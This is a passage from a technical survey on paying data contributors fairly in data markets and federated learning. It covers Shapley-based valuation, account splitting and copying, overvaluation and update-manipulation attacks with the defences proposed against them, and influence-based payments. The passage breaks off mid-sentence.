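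The opening example is the core of an impossibility proof. Suppose a rule pays every reported account exactly its Shapley value. When A has one account, there are two indispensable accounts, each with a Shapley value of 1/2, so A receives 1/2. After A splits its data across two accounts, there are three indispensable accounts, each with a Shapley value of 1/3, so A receives 2/3 and gains from the split. Burnat and Davidson conclude that no rule can both pay reported accounts their exact Shapley values and protect against all splits, even if adding data never lowers value and every set of data is worth either 0 or 1.

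Qi and Zhu (2024), in *Mechanism for Collaborative Federated Learning*, reach a similar conclusion for a version of the Shapley value in which contributors also choose how many records to supply. Here too, only one rule satisfies the fairness axioms and distributes the whole revenue, and that rule rewards splitting a dataset across accounts.

The theorem concerns the Shapley value of *accounts*, so a payer can avoid its result by using another semivalue or by applying the Shapley formula to something other than accounts. As with copies, a payer who knows who owns the accounts can merge each owner's accounts first. Dividing the revenue equally among all records both balances the budget and resists splitting, but it pays for volume and therefore rewards copying. It is hard to find units that contributors cannot multiply and that still reflect what the data are worth.

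### Valuing clusters instead of accounts

Burnat and Davidson's own proposal, the quotient semivalue, replaces accounts with clusters of data that appear to belong together. The payer proceeds as follows.

1. Compare the submitted items and link any two that appear to have the same origin. The evidence can be matching file hashes, similar embeddings (the lists of numbers by which a neural network represents a text or image), licence information or a record of where each item came from.
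2. Put all items that are connected through such links, directly or through others, into one cluster.
3. Replace each cluster with a canonical representative. The simplest version keeps one copy of each identical item. Others keep a fixed number of items per cluster, or keep everything but cap the cluster's total weight in training.
4. Train models on different sets of clusters and compute a semivalue for each cluster.
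5. Divide each cluster's value among the accounts that have data in it.

The third step is necessary because a cluster with ten copies of a record would otherwise still pull the model towards that record. This step protects only the payments, so the copies will still distort the final model if the payer trains it on the raw submissions.

In the opening example, if the payer links A's two accounts, there are again two clusters worth 1/2 each, and A's accounts share 1/2 between them. Burnat and Davidson prove that a manipulation gains the contributor nothing if two conditions hold. All the clusters and their representatives must stay the same, and the contributor's accounts must together receive the same share of every cluster as the single honest account would. This follows because neither the value of any cluster nor the contributor's share of it changes.

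Real evidence is imperfect, so they also bound the error. The difference between a contributor's total pay after the manipulation and the honest pay is at most

$$E_{\text{share}}+E_{\text{escape}}+E_{\text{drift}}+2K\eta.$$

The first term is what the contributor gains inside existing clusters by having more accounts there. The second is the value of clusters that are counted as new but derive from old data, for example because a paraphrase differed too much for the payer to link it to the original. The third measures how much the values of the contributor's original clusters have changed. In the last term, $K$ is the number of clusters after the manipulation and $\eta$ is the largest error in estimating any cluster's value.

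The bound shows where the payer can lose money, but it is hard to use as a guarantee because three of its terms depend on the manipulation that the payer has not detected. It also does not cover manipulations that merge several of a contributor's honest clusters into one.

### Copies are easier to catch than splits

Burnat and Davidson tested the method on an artificial classification task with eight contributors holding 60 examples each. They trained logistic regression models, let one contributor manipulate, and averaged the results over 50 random seeds. The table gives the manipulation gains.

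| Payment rule | Split into three accounts, no copies | Exact copies spread over accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Equal pay per account | 2.40 | 2.39 |
| Equal pay per record | 1.00 | 1.77 |
| Shapley over accounts | 1.60 | 1.74 |
| Banzhaf over accounts, unscaled | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| Leave-one-out over accounts | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Quotient Shapley, links from similarity | 1.61 | 0.96 |
| Quotient Shapley, true owners known | 1.00 | 0.96 |

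Linking similar items removed the whole gain from both exact copies and near-copies. But it did nothing against a plain split, because the three accounts contained no similar records to link. Records of origin didn't help either, since each example had its own origin. Only knowing the true owners brought the gain from splitting down to 1.

Most of the gain from spreading copied data across accounts seems to come from the extra accounts, not the copying. Under Shapley, a contributor who copied data and spread the copies gained 74%, while one who split without copying gained 60%. Splitting across two accounts gained 37%, and across four, 78%. These gains are all well below the formula for indispensable data, which multiplies pay by 2.40 for three accounts among eight contributors. Splitting can still pay more than the formula predicts. In a single run with eight contributors of 100 news articles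 each, a three-way split multiplied the splitter's pay by 3.96.

Leave-one-out and Banzhaf look safe from splitting in the table, but the leave-one-out figures are very noisy, with standard errors of about 0.4. Scaling up the Banzhaf payments so that they add up to the full revenue could make splitting profitable.

### When the payer links the wrong accounts

A payer who links accounts too readily can make matters worse than having no defence. Suppose that in the opening example the payer mistakenly puts B's data in the same cluster as A's. The cluster is worth the entire revenue, and if the payer divides that revenue equally among the three accounts, A again gets 2/3 because it holds two of them.

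Burnat and Davidson measured this by starting from the true owners and adding random errors. The contributor submitted near-copies from several accounts, which would have brought a gain of 1.71 under the ordinary Shapley value. The gain was only 1.13 when the payer missed 40% of the true links. When the payer wrongly linked pairs that belonged to different contributors, the gain was 1.20 with 5% of those pairs linked, 1.89 with 20%, and 2.46 with 40%. More wrong links also moved honest contributors' payments further from the correct amounts, while missed links hardly affected them.

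Much of this harm comes from dividing a cluster's value equally among accounts. Dividing it according to the number of distinct records each account supplied reduced the gain from 1.80 to 1.38 in a repeat of the test with 20% wrong links. However, the payer then needs a fixed rule for who gets credit when two accounts submit the same record.

How similar two items must be before the payer links them depends on the kind of data. Burnat and Davidson used cosine similarity, which is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction. For the CIFAR-10 images, strict thresholds of 0.90 and above removed the gain from near-copies. For news articles the result was reversed, with 0.90 and below working and stricter thresholds failing. Two further collections show both kinds of failure:

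- For film reviews, thresholds from 0.78 to 0.90 brought the gain down to 1.01. At 0.95 the near-copies escaped and the gain was 1.92, about the same as without any defence. At 0.50 it was 2.02, because the payer linked honest contributors with one another.
- For another set of images, STL-10, everything from 0.80 to 0.95 gave a gain of 1.00. But ordinary Shapley payment had also given 1.00, so there was nothing to repair. A threshold of 0.65 created a gain of 2.00 where none had existed.

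The reversal arises from how the near-copies were made, which was by adding a fixed amount of random noise to each embedding. The image embeddings had a length of about 28, so the noise barely changed their direction, and their similarity to the originals stayed at 0.9998. The text embeddings had a length of 1, and the same noise lowered their similarity to about 0.92. A threshold of 0.95 therefore catches the altered images and misses the altered texts.

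Burnat and Davidson suggest a check before use. The payer simulates the honest market to find the lowest threshold at which few clusters mix different owners, then simulates near-copies to find the highest threshold that still catches them. Unless the second threshold is comfortably above the first, the payer should not rely on similarity. They computed the range for STL-10 before testing the defence, and it held up. But random noise changes a copy only slightly, and a contributor who rewrites a text or has a model paraphrase it may move the embedding much further. The safe range would then be narrower, or might not exist.

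### Adding up the value of single records

Lee and colleagues avoid the question of who owns which account. Their Faithful Group Shapley Value computes a Shapley value for every single record, as if each had its own owner, and pays an account the sum for its records:

$$\mathrm{FGSV}(S)=\sum_{i\in S}\mathrm{SV}(i).$$

The rule pays everyone as though each record were in its own account. Moving a record from one account to another doesn't change its value, so contributors gain nothing by splitting their data. For example, if A holds two indispensable records and B holds one, A receives 2/3 of the revenue whether A uses one account or two. The rule also distributes the full revenue. The impossibility theorem doesn't apply because an account's pay is no longer the account's own Shapley value.

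Lee and colleagues show that no other rule satisfies both Shapley's axioms, adapted to groups, and faithfulness, their requirement that a group's pay not depend on how the other contributors divide their data into groups. Faithfulness means that splitting everyone else's data into single records doesn't change what group $S$ receives. Each of those records must receive its ordinary Shapley value, since its pay would be the same if $S$ were split up too. The payments must add up to the revenue, so what remains for $S$ is the sum of its own records' values.

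They demonstrated the difference with Stable Diffusion, an image generator, which they trained further on 30 logo images from each of four brands. They then divided the royalties for generated logos by how much each brand's images had contributed. When they split the Google and Sprite images into two accounts each, with 20 and 10 images, ordinary Shapley payment over accounts gave both Google and Sprite a larger share than Vodafone, even for images generated in response to a request for a Vodafone logo. Under the faithful rule, the split barely changed the shares.

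The main drawback is the amount of computation. Six contributors form only 64 sets, but they may hold thousands of records. Lee and colleagues reduce the work by estimating the sum for a group directly. For larger training sets, they compare two models trained on sets that differ in one record, which comes from the group for one model and from outside it for the other. If performance is stable enough when single records change, the number of models to train grows only slightly faster than the number of records $n$, whereas adding up separate estimates for each record takes on the order of $n^2$. Even so, 20,000 records would require at least tens of thousands of training runs. Many models also can't learn anything from a handful of records, so Lee and colleagues pad very small training sets with uninformative data, such as records with shuffled labels.

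The rule does not stop copying, because each copy counts as another record. Lee and colleagues say that defending against both copying and splitting is an open problem for general utility functions. Burnat and Davidson propose combining the two methods by first collapsing copies into clusters, then giving each account the sum of its clusters' Shapley values. This works in theory if every cluster has one clear owner and the payer detects the copies, but they have not tested it.

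Valuing records separately also creates an incentive to withhold data. Suppose A has two similar records and B has one indispensable record. The model is worth 0.9 with B's record and either of A's, 1 with all three, and nothing otherwise. The faithful rule pays A 0.37 for both records. If A withholds one, A earns 0.45 for the other because no similar record shares the credit, and the payer gets a worse model. Under ordinary Shapley payment over accounts, A would receive 0.50 for both records and 0.45 for one, so A would submit both.

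Dütting, Henzinger and Weber (2009), in *On the Pricing of Recommendations and Recommending Strategically*, found the same incentive among people who earn money by recommending products and can withhold some of their arguments. Their remedy is the anonymity-proof Shapley value, a rule from earlier work on games with anonymous players. It calculates each item's relative value from all the items the players possess, then divides the actual revenue among the submitted items in those proportions. In the example, A's pay would drop to 0.20 if A withheld a record. But the payer would have to know what the withheld data are worth, which is difficult in a data market. Qi and Zhu also object to the amount of computation required, and point out that the rule satisfies linearity only when everyone submits everything.

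### Fake accounts in federated learning

In federated learning the payer never sees the records, so comparing them is hard and valuing them individually is even harder. Qi and Zhu study what contributors would do in this setting if they could open as many accounts as they liked. In their model, the value of the joint result depends only on the total number of records, and each additional record adds less than the one before. They prove that splitting an account in two then always increases its owner's pay under their version of the Shapley value, so contributors keep splitting until every account holds a single record.

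At that point all accounts are alike and earn the same, so the payer is in effect paying by volume. When everyone splits, much of the advantage of splitting also disappears. In the example with smooth diminishing returns, A and B would each be back at 8.

Splitting a dataset across accounts also means the platform needs more rounds of training. Each account trains on its own data, and the platform averages the results after each round. The less data an account has, the more its result differs from the others between averages, and the more rounds are needed. In Qi and Zhu's derivation, the number of rounds grows with the number of accounts to the power of 3/4. In a small example with two contributors of eight records each, splitting each contributor's data between two accounts raised the number of rounds needed from 6 to 19.

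Qi and Zhu also simulated six hospitals with 23,247 images of skin lesions, which a model had to sort into eight classes. After six averaging rounds, accuracy was 73% with one account per hospital, 63% with two and 54% with ten. With ten accounts, increasing the rounds to 48 raised accuracy only to 56%. They imposed these splits, so the experiment measures the damage from splitting, not how readily hospitals would do it.

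They recommend leave-one-out payment, which they call the marginal contribution mechanism. With diminishing returns, it discourages splitting because removing one of A's accounts does little harm while the other remains. In the smooth example, A's pay falls from 6 to 5.24 after a split. However, the payments add up to less than the revenue, and the platform keeps the rest. Qi and Zhu argue that contributors can still be better off in total if averaging rounds are expensive enough, since there are fewer to pay for.

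Scaling the leave-one-out payments up to the full revenue would not restore the incentive to split, as long as returns diminish. The other contributors' leave-one-out values don't depend on how A splits its data, so if splitting lowers A's total, it also lowers A's share of the revenue. But the scaled rule no longer satisfies linearity, and under it A could take the whole revenue by submitting a copy of B's file.

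The protection also depends on diminishing returns. Qi and Zhu acknowledge that both rules may encourage splitting when contributors hold different kinds of information about the same cases, such as blood tests and scans, and the data is worth more combined than separately. In the example at the beginning, where both contributors were indispensable, splitting doubled A's leave-one-out claim.

### Checking identities and charging for accounts

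The most direct remedy is to allow each contributor only one account. Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions, has such a rule, but Qi and Zhu doubt that a large remote platform can easily enforce rules like this on their own. They cite a *Business Insider* report that companies that pay people to produce AI training data had found one person controlling several accounts. The computer scientist John Douceur argued in 2002 that a distributed system cannot prevent people from creating multiple identities unless it has a trusted authority or ties each identity to a scarce resource.

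An identity check supplies the trusted authority. Burnat and Davidson list the "know your customer" checks that banks perform, along with links between accounts, similar patterns of behaviour and licence information. In their scheme, only these kinds of evidence can expose a split when the accounts' data don't overlap. Contributors also lose some privacy, which matters when the data are medical records. A passport check establishes that a person exists but not that the data in the account are theirs. A company can pass its data to real subsidiaries, and an individual can recruit friends. To detect this, the payer would have to find out who ultimately receives the money.

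Charging for accounts provides the scarce resource. When all $n$ contributors are indispensable, Burnat and Davidson calculate that going from $k$ to $k+1$ accounts brings the splitter an additional

$$\frac{n-1}{(n+k-1)(n+k)}$$

of the revenue. This shrinks with every account, so any fixed cost per account eventually stops the splitting. But stopping it at the first account can be expensive. With two contributors, the fee would have to exceed 1/6 of the revenue. With ten, it would have to exceed 8.2%, when each honest contributor earns 10%. If the payer cannot tell first accounts from later ones and has to charge for all of them, honest contributors would keep less than a fifth of their pay.

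With the smooth diminishing returns of the earlier example, a fee of 0.1 on an honest payment of 8 would be enough to deter splitting, because the first split brings A only 0.085. A small fee is therefore useful where splitting gains little, but the fee needed where splitting gains most would be unaffordable. Identity checks have the advantage of making the second account much harder to open than the first, since the contributor has to find another real person or company to hold it.

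## Misreporting data while its value is being measured

A contributor with a single, verified account can still gain by using one set of data when the payer measures its value and another in the real training. This is possible in federated learning, where privacy rules or commercial interests keep contributors from sharing their records, so they train the model on their own machines and return only the results.

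A payer that measures value by repeating the training on different subsets has to trust contributors to use the records it requests. Zheng and colleagues call abuse of this trust a data overvaluation attack. The final model already exists when the repeat runs begin, so an attacker can send anything during them without making that model worse.

### Raising some scores and lowering others

In their setting, each contributor's dataset consists of several blocks of different kinds of records. The payer values every block, partly to choose the best ones for the next model, and a contributor's value is the sum over their blocks. Any linear value, including every semivalue, is a weighted sum of model scores,

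$$\phi_i=\sum_{S}\beta_i(S)\,U(S),$$

where $S$ now stands for a set of blocks. Contributor $i$ gains by raising the scores that have a positive weight $\beta_i(S)$ and lowering those that have a negative one.

Suppose A's data consist of two equal blocks, $A_1$ and $A_2$, and B's data of one. The Shapley formula for three blocks then gives A

$$\tfrac{2}{3}U(A_1A_2B)+\tfrac{1}{3}U(A_1A_2)+\tfrac{1}{6}\big[U(A_1)+U(A_2)\big]-\tfrac{1}{3}U(B)-\tfrac{1}{6}\big[U(A_1B)+U(A_2B)\big].$$

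The first score belongs to the final model and is fixed at 16. The table uses the earlier example with smooth diminishing returns to show how A can affect the other scores.

| Data the payer asks for | Weight in A's pay | Honest score | What A does | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of A's blocks (two runs) | +1/6 each | 5.64 | Trains on both blocks | 10 |
| One of A's blocks and B's data (two runs) | −1/6 each | 13.38 | Trains on scrambled records | 10 |
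| Both of A's blocks | +1/3 | 10 | Nothing | 10 |
| B's data | −1/3 | 10 | Doesn't take part | 10 |

The new score in the second row is 10 if A's scrambled records leave the model no better than B's data alone would make it. A's pay then rises from 8.08 to 10.67, a manipulation gain of 1.32, and B's falls from 7.92 to 5.33. If A could ruin those two models completely, A would collect 14 of the 16.

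Shapley values add up to a fixed total, so whatever A gains, the others lose. Banzhaf and other values that don't add up to a fixed total are slightly harder to exploit, because a change that raises A's value may also raise B's. Zheng and colleagues' attacker therefore doesn't change a score if doing so would move both values in the same direction.

The payer could try to hide which other contributors are taking part in a run, but Zheng and colleagues report that this doesn't stop the attack, because the attacker can use the average weight instead. In the example, the weights for one of A's blocks with and without B cancel out, and A still gains by training on both blocks every time. That raises the score by 4.36 when B is absent and by only 2.62 when B is present. A is paid 8.67, the same amount it would get for entering a full copy of its data from a second account.

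### How much the attack gained

Zheng and colleagues tried the attack on seven tasks, including predicting apartment rents, recognising handwritten digits and classifying news articles. They used three kinds of federated learning, in which contributors return trained models, numerical representations of their data, or predictions. They ran each of the 21 combinations of task and method 15 times, with three contributors, one of them chosen at random as the attacker each time. The average changes were as follows.

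| Value | Attacker | The other two together |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley | +77% | −90% |
| Leave-one-out | +97% | 0% |
| Beta Shapley | +85% | −35% |
| Banzhaf | +51% | −71% |

These percentages are symmetric, meaning the change is divided by the average of the old and new values. A doubling is therefore a 67% rise, and the figure can't exceed 200% if both values are positive. A rise of 77% is a manipulation gain of about 2.25, well above the gains from copying or splitting in most of the experiments described so far.

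Leave-one-out values rise so much because the honest value is small, since removing one block out of many hardly changes the score. An attacker who owns at least two blocks also takes part in every run that determines this value, and can spoil all of them. In the example, A's honest leave-one-out total is 2 × (16 − 13.38) = 5.24, and spoiling the two runs raises it to 12. On the rent task, the symmetric rise was 177% to 187%, or a 16-fold to 30-fold increase. The other contributors' values stayed the same because they depend on runs that use all of the attacker's data, and the attacker has nothing better to submit in those runs.

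The attack also misled the payer about which blocks to keep, which can damage the next model even though the attack leaves the current one intact. When the payer kept only blocks with an above-average Shapley value, the next model performed 8% worse on average than it would have with unmanipulated values, and 34% to 39% worse on a set of Yahoo texts.

### Counting only complete datasets

Zheng and colleagues work out which linear values are safe, on the assumption that each contributor believes their full dataset produces the best model. Honest reporting is then a contributor's best choice, given their beliefs about the others, if and only if two conditions hold for every repeat run they take part in:

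- If the run uses only part of the contributor's data, its score has no weight in the contributor's own value or in the others' combined value.
- If the run uses all of the contributor's data, its score has a weight of at least zero in their own value and at most zero in the others' combined value.

The first condition removes any reason to cheat when the payer asks for a single block. Under the second, the contributor wants the highest possible score, which honest data achieve by assumption. If the values must also add up to the model's full worth, they can depend only on runs in which every participant uses all their data.

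Their own rule, Truth-Shapley, meets these conditions in two stages. The payer first computes the ordinary Shapley value over contributors, treating each dataset as a whole. For A and B this is

$$\phi_A=\tfrac{1}{2}U(AB)+\tfrac{1}{2}U(A)-\tfrac{1}{2}U(B),$$

and both receive 8. The payer then divides A's 8 between A's blocks by a second Shapley calculation, in which the worth of a set of blocks is what A would have earned in the first stage by contributing only those. Zheng and colleagues prove that no other rule satisfies linearity, efficiency, and the symmetry and null-player conditions applied separately to contributors and to the blocks within each dataset.

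When used to pay contributors, Truth-Shapley is the same Shapley value that Jia and colleagues and Ghorbani and Zou would compute for whole datasets. The overvaluation attack arises only when a payer adds up the values of smaller pieces. Valuing whole datasets also takes far fewer runs, although the second stage adds some if the payer wants values for the blocks.

The attacker's measured gain under Truth-Shapley was exactly zero in all 21 combinations. The attack's design guarantees this result on any task. The attacker raises a score by training on their full dataset, which they already do in every run that counts, and never lowers a score that has a positive weight in their own value. The experiment therefore confirms the algebra but doesn't show how Truth-Shapley would perform against someone who finds better data for the repeat runs.

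When everyone is honest, Truth-Shapley selects data nearly as well as ordinary Shapley over blocks. Models trained on the blocks it ranked highest scored 63.8 on average, against 63.7 for ordinary Shapley. When the payer kept all blocks with above-average values, the scores were 66.1 for Truth-Shapley and 67.5 for ordinary Shapley.

### Is the full dataset always the best?

Zheng and colleagues defend their assumption by arguing that contributors who knew of better data would have used it in the final model, because they would have earned more. The argument is convincing for a single model, but the assumption has to hold for every set of other contributors, and the best data to train on can depend on who else contributes.

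Suppose A can download public data similar to B's. The data would add nothing to the joint model but would raise the score of A's solo run from 10 to 14. Truth-Shapley would then pay A (16 + 14 − 10)/2 = 10 instead of 8. If the public data slightly harmed the joint model, or if A had to pay for each use, A would have a reason to use them only in the solo run. Contributors also return trained models, so even with the right data, A could train more carefully when the payer is measuring value than it did for the final model.

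The theorem applies only to the contributors' totals. Under Truth-Shapley, runs with only one of A's blocks no longer affect A's total, but they still determine how that total is divided between the blocks. A contributor who wants the payer to choose a particular block for the next model can therefore still cheat in those runs.

The rule also assumes that nobody splits their data across accounts. If A enters each block from a separate account, the formula for three blocks applies again and A can collect 10.67. Lee and colleagues' remedy for splitting, which pays for every record separately, makes this worse in federated learning. It gives weight to models trained on part of a contributor's data, so a contributor wouldn't need a second account. No rule that satisfies Lee and colleagues' axioms can also meet Zheng and colleagues' conditions, so a payer who can't see the data has to rely on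 identity checks to prevent splitting.

### Measuring without repeat runs

Many federated systems do no repeat training because it takes so much computation. In each round, every contributor trains the model locally and sends one update, which is the resulting change to the model. The payer averages the updates of different subsets of contributors, tests the resulting models, and computes each contributor's Shapley value for the round. A contributor's overall value is the total or average over all rounds.

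This rules out the overvaluation attack, since the same update counts in every subset and in the real model. But contributors can still choose the update that scores best. *ACE* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) attacks a simple score that rewards updates for pointing in the same direction as the combined one. The attacker predicts the next combined model and sends an update that resembles it, without training on good data.

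The same idea works against Shapley-based scores. Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*, simulated ten contributors who each held about 3,000 images from only some of the classes. The attacker was the contributor with the lowest value. In each round it used an image generator to make a small batch of artificial images of the classes it lacked, and adjusted them until three things were true:

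- training on them would move the model in the direction in which it had just moved;
- the size of the change was similar to that of the model's last move;
- the current model could recognise the images as members of their classes.

The attacker then trained on these images together with its real ones and sent the result. Across three image collections and three types of neural network, it rose from tenth place to between second and seventh. In a separate test, an attacker that used no artificial images and only sent an update in the direction of the model's recent movement rose from tenth to seventh. Contributors who already ranked near the top had little to gain.

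The accuracy figures don't support the argument that the attacker deserved the higher score for supplying missing classes. With the attack, the final model was less accurate in six of the nine settings, by up to 4.4 percentage points, and more accurate in three, by up to 7.1. On average it lost 0.7 points, while the attacker overtook at least three honest contributors every time. It is harder to say what the higher score would be worth in money, because Gao and colleagues shift all the values so that the lowest is about zero before turning them into shares. The attacker's honest share is therefore close to zero in most settings, so a manipulation gain would mean little.

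Truth-Shapley doesn't protect against Gao and colleagues' attacker, because its guarantee assumes the data used for the final model is fixed, and the attacker changes its updates in the real training. A common defence against poisoning, which discards updates far from the rest, identified the attacker in at most 2% of rounds, while picking one contributor at random would have succeeded in 10%.

### Attackers who know the test

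In *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, Pejo, Biczok and colleagues (2025) gave their attacker much more information. It had the payer's test data and saw all the other contributors' updates before sending its own. Five contributors trained a model on census records. By directly searching for the update with the highest score, the attacker raised its estimated Shapley value by 236% when everyone had similar data and by 39% when their data differed. Its leave-one-out value rose by 2,120% and 3,862%, respectively.

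The leave-one-out percentages are again very large because the starting values were tiny. When everyone had similar data, the attacker's leave-one-out value rose by only 0.0037, and its Shapley value rose by 0.0044. A payer with a fixed price per unit of value would therefore lose about the same under both rules. A payer who scales the values up to distribute a fixed revenue would lose far more under leave-one-out, because the leave-one-out values are all so small that 0.0037 is a large part of their sum.

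The attack also lowered the joint model's test loss, so Pejo and colleagues conclude that the attacker deserves the higher score by the agreed measure. That conclusion depends on whether the improvement carries over to new data, because an update fitted to the test records can score well without making the model more useful.

The opposite attack uses an update that lowers a chosen rival's score. It needed only 1% to 3% of the test data and worked best when the rival's data were unlike everyone else's. On the census task, when contributors' data differed, it cut the rival's leave-one-out value by 263% on average, turning a positive contribution into a negative one. But the attacker's own value fell further than the rival's in every setting, so the attack makes sense only for someone who wants to drive a competitor out. Repeating it over several rounds also ruined the joint model, which the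 payer would notice.

### The choice of averaging method

Scores can be wrong even without an attacker, because they depend on how the payer combines the updates. Pejo and colleagues showed this with five contributors whose image labels were increasingly wrong, from all correct for the first to entirely random for the fifth. They compared plain averaging with two methods designed to resist bad updates. Krum uses only the update closest to its neighbours, and Zeno averages the updates that most improve the model on trusted data. The table gives each contributor's share of the total score; an equal share would be 20%.

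| Score and averaging method | All labels correct | All labels random |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the combined update, plain averaging | 21.5% | 17.3% |
| Similarity to the combined update, Zeno | 21.1% | 17.0% |
| Similarity to the combined update, Krum | 18.8% | 21.2% |
| Estimated Shapley, plain averaging | 20.3% | 18.9% |
| Estimated Shapley, Zeno | 18.7% | 18.7% |
| Estimated Shapley, Krum | 19.4% | 20.3% |

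With Krum, the similarity score would have paid more for random labels than for correct ones. Pejo and colleagues suspect that Krum had trouble choosing because four of the five contributors had at least some wrong labels. The estimated Shapley value barely distinguished the two contributors under any method, and its shares varied between repetitions by more than the differences in the table. The estimate skips many subsets to save time, so an exact calculation might have done better.

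A payer who chooses the similarity score because it detects random labels is also partly paying by volume. When one contributor held 51% of the data and another held 6%, plain averaging gave the larger contributor most of the influence on the combined update. The similarity score gave the larger contributor 56% of the total and the smaller one 5%, while the estimated Shapley value gave them 19% and 20%.

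### When contributors measure each other

In peer-to-peer federated learning there is no central payer who receives all the updates. Contributors exchange models with their neighbours in a network, and only they can measure what a neighbour's training has added. Anada, Kaneko and colleagues (2025), in *TRIP-Shapley*, describe two ways to cheat:

- Contributors can simply report a higher score for themselves, or for a friend.
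- They can send their neighbours a spoiled version of the model they had before training. The neighbours compare it with the version after training and see a large improvement. As in the overvaluation attack, the contributor gains by making the comparison model worse.

With 25 contributors and evenly spread data, the two together multiplied the cheating contributors' combined score by up to 8.13 under an existing method and up to 4.02 under Anada and colleagues' method without protection. When the contributors' data differed widely, the factor reached 158.9.

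The fix adds a coordinator who sees the reported scores but not the models. If one report about a contributor differs greatly from the other neighbours' reports, the coordinator replaces it with an estimate based on all the reports. The neighbours also reject any starting model that performs worse than their own. On evenly spread data, this kept the gain below 2.22.

Comparing reports works only under demanding conditions. The coordinator and a majority in every neighbourhood must be honest, nobody may open extra accounts, and honest neighbours must see roughly the same contribution, which is less likely when their data differ. The attackers in the experiment also didn't try to avoid detection. When several attackers cooperated, the coordinator caught all of them, but in an average round it also replaced the reports of six or seven honest contributors. Anada and colleagues didn't measure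 how much this changed the honest contributors' final scores.

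## Payments by influence on a test set

A payer can also value individual records by their influence, or how much each lowers the model's error on a test set. Richardson, Filos-Ratsikas and Faltings proved that honest reporting is an equilibrium when pay is proportional to influence (*Rewarding High-Quality Data via Influence for Linear Regression*, 2019). Under a related rule that pays a fixed sum for the most influential records, contributors have multiplied their pay by slightly altering their data.

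### Exact influence and its approximation

Let $\hat\theta$ be the parameters of a model trained on $n$ records, $\hat\theta_{-j}$ the parameters after retraining without record $z_j$, and $R(T,\theta)$ the average loss on a test set $T$. The exact influence of the record is

$$\mathrm{infl}(z_j)=R(T,\hat\theta_{-j})-R(T,\hat\theta).$$

A record's influence is its leave-one-out value, measured by how much the record lowers test loss. A positive influence means that the record makes the model better.

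For example, suppose three contributors report the temperature at the same place and the payer estimates it by averaging their reports, which is the simplest case of linear regression. The loss is the squared difference between the estimate and the average of independent test readings, which is 10 degrees. If the reports are 9, 10 and 14, the estimate is 11 and the loss is 1. Without the report of 9, the estimate would be 12 and the loss 4, so that report has an influence of 3.

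Exact influence takes one retraining per record. The usual shortcut, which Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied to modern machine learning in 2017, starts from the fact that the gradients $g_j$ of all the training records add up to zero in a fully trained model. Removing one record upsets this balance, and the parameters move by about $H^{-1}g_j/n$, where the matrix $H$ (the Hessian) describes how sharply the training loss curves. Multiplying the move by the gradient of the test loss, $g_T$, gives

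$$\mathrm{infl}(z_j)\approx\frac{1}{n}\,g_T^{\top}H^{-1}g_j.$$

The payer needs to compute $H^{-1}$ only once for all the records. But these influences add up to zero because the gradients do. A payer who used them directly as payments would have to charge some contributors exactly as much in total as it paid the others, however good the model was.

Richardson and colleagues therefore include the next term of the approximation, both in the move of the parameters and in its effect on the test loss:

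$$\Delta_j=\frac{1}{n}H^{-1}g_j+\frac{1}{n^2}H^{-1}H_jH^{-1}g_j,\qquad \mathrm{infl}(z_j)\approx\Big(g_T+\tfrac12 H_T\Delta_j\Big)\cdot\Delta_j.$$

Here $H_j$ and $H_T$ are the Hessians for the single record and for the test set. The new term $\tfrac12\Delta_j^{\top}H_T\Delta_j$ is never negative in linear regression, so the influences no longer cancel.

| Report | Exact influence | First-order | Second-order |
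|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3.00 | 1.33 | 2.57 |
| 10 | 1.25 | 0.67 | 1.09 |
| 14 | −0.75 | −2.00 | −0.89 |
| Total | 3.50 | 0 | 2.77 |

With only three records, even the second-order figures are rough. With 1,000 training records, Richardson and colleagues found that the second-order formula had a relative error of 0.01% for predicting red wine quality, compared with 1.6% for the first-order formula. For predicting crime rates, the errors were 0.3% and 16%, respectively.

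### Why honest reporting is an equilibrium

In their scheme, each contributor supplies one record and is paid that record's influence multiplied by a constant $\alpha$. The theorem assumes that contributors believe the errors in their observations average zero. If everyone else reports honestly, a contributor then maximises their expected influence by reporting what they observed.

1. The payment depends on two test losses. The loss without the contributor's record is the same whatever the contributor reports.
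2. The contributor therefore earns most by making the loss of the final model as low as possible, which is also what the payer wants.
3. The test data come from the true distribution, so on average the loss is lowest for the model closest to the truth.
4. The contributor doesn't know the truth and has only the observation to go by. Since its error averages zero, any deliberate change would be expected to move the model away from the truth.
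5. Honest reporting therefore brings the highest expected influence, and the payer sets $\alpha$ high enough to cover the effort of making an observation.

A contributor who measures 9 degrees and has no other information expects the true temperature to be 9, though it could be higher or lower. Reporting 8 or 10 would increase the expected squared error.

### When contributors know more than their own reading

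The fourth step fails if the contributor has other information. Suppose a thermometer shows 30 degrees on a date when 20 is normal, and the contributor trusts both figures equally. The best estimate of the truth is 25, so reporting 25 has a higher expected payment than reporting 30. The payer then receives a mixture of the measurement and the contributor's expectation. If many contributors shift their reports towards the same wrong expectation, their errors no longer cancel out.

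A contributor who knows the current model can also profit by exaggerating. If the first two reports average 12 and the third contributor knows that the true value is 10, reporting 10 lowers the average to 11.33 and earns 2.22. Reporting 6 lowers it to exactly 10 and earns 4, a manipulation gain of 1.8. The false report improves the payer's estimate at first but will distort it as more honest reports arrive.

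A known bias in the instrument is less of a problem. A contributor who knows that their thermometer always reads two degrees too high earns the most by subtracting two degrees before reporting, and the payer would presumably welcome that correction.

*Budget-Bounded Incentives for Federated Learning* (Richardson, Filos-Ratsikas and Faltings, 2020) extends the scheme and states explicitly the assumption that contributors know neither the true distribution nor the payer's model. This is hard to reconcile with federated learning, where the payer sends the current model to every contributor. Knowledge of the test set would be even more useful to a contributor, who could then fit records to it.

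### Made-up data and dishonest test data

With a trusted test set, the 2020 chapter proves the stronger result that each contributor's best choice is either to be honest or to drop out, whatever the others report. Someone who has observed nothing, and knows nothing about the distribution or the model, expects any invented report to have zero influence. Because the payer deducts a tiny amount from each payment, inventing data loses money on average. Someone who has made an observation expects a positive influence, if we also assume that real data are not expected to make the model worse. A large enough $\alpha$ then makes the effort worthwhile.

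The result depends heavily on contributors' ignorance. A person who knows that body temperature is usually about 37°C can enter 37 without measuring anyone and still expect to improve a model that has little data so far.

Richardson and colleagues also calculate what happens when some contributors invent data according to a common pattern. Let $p$ be the share of honest records, and let $r$ be the mean squared difference between the model the honest data would give and the one the invented data would give. On an honest test set, the influences are

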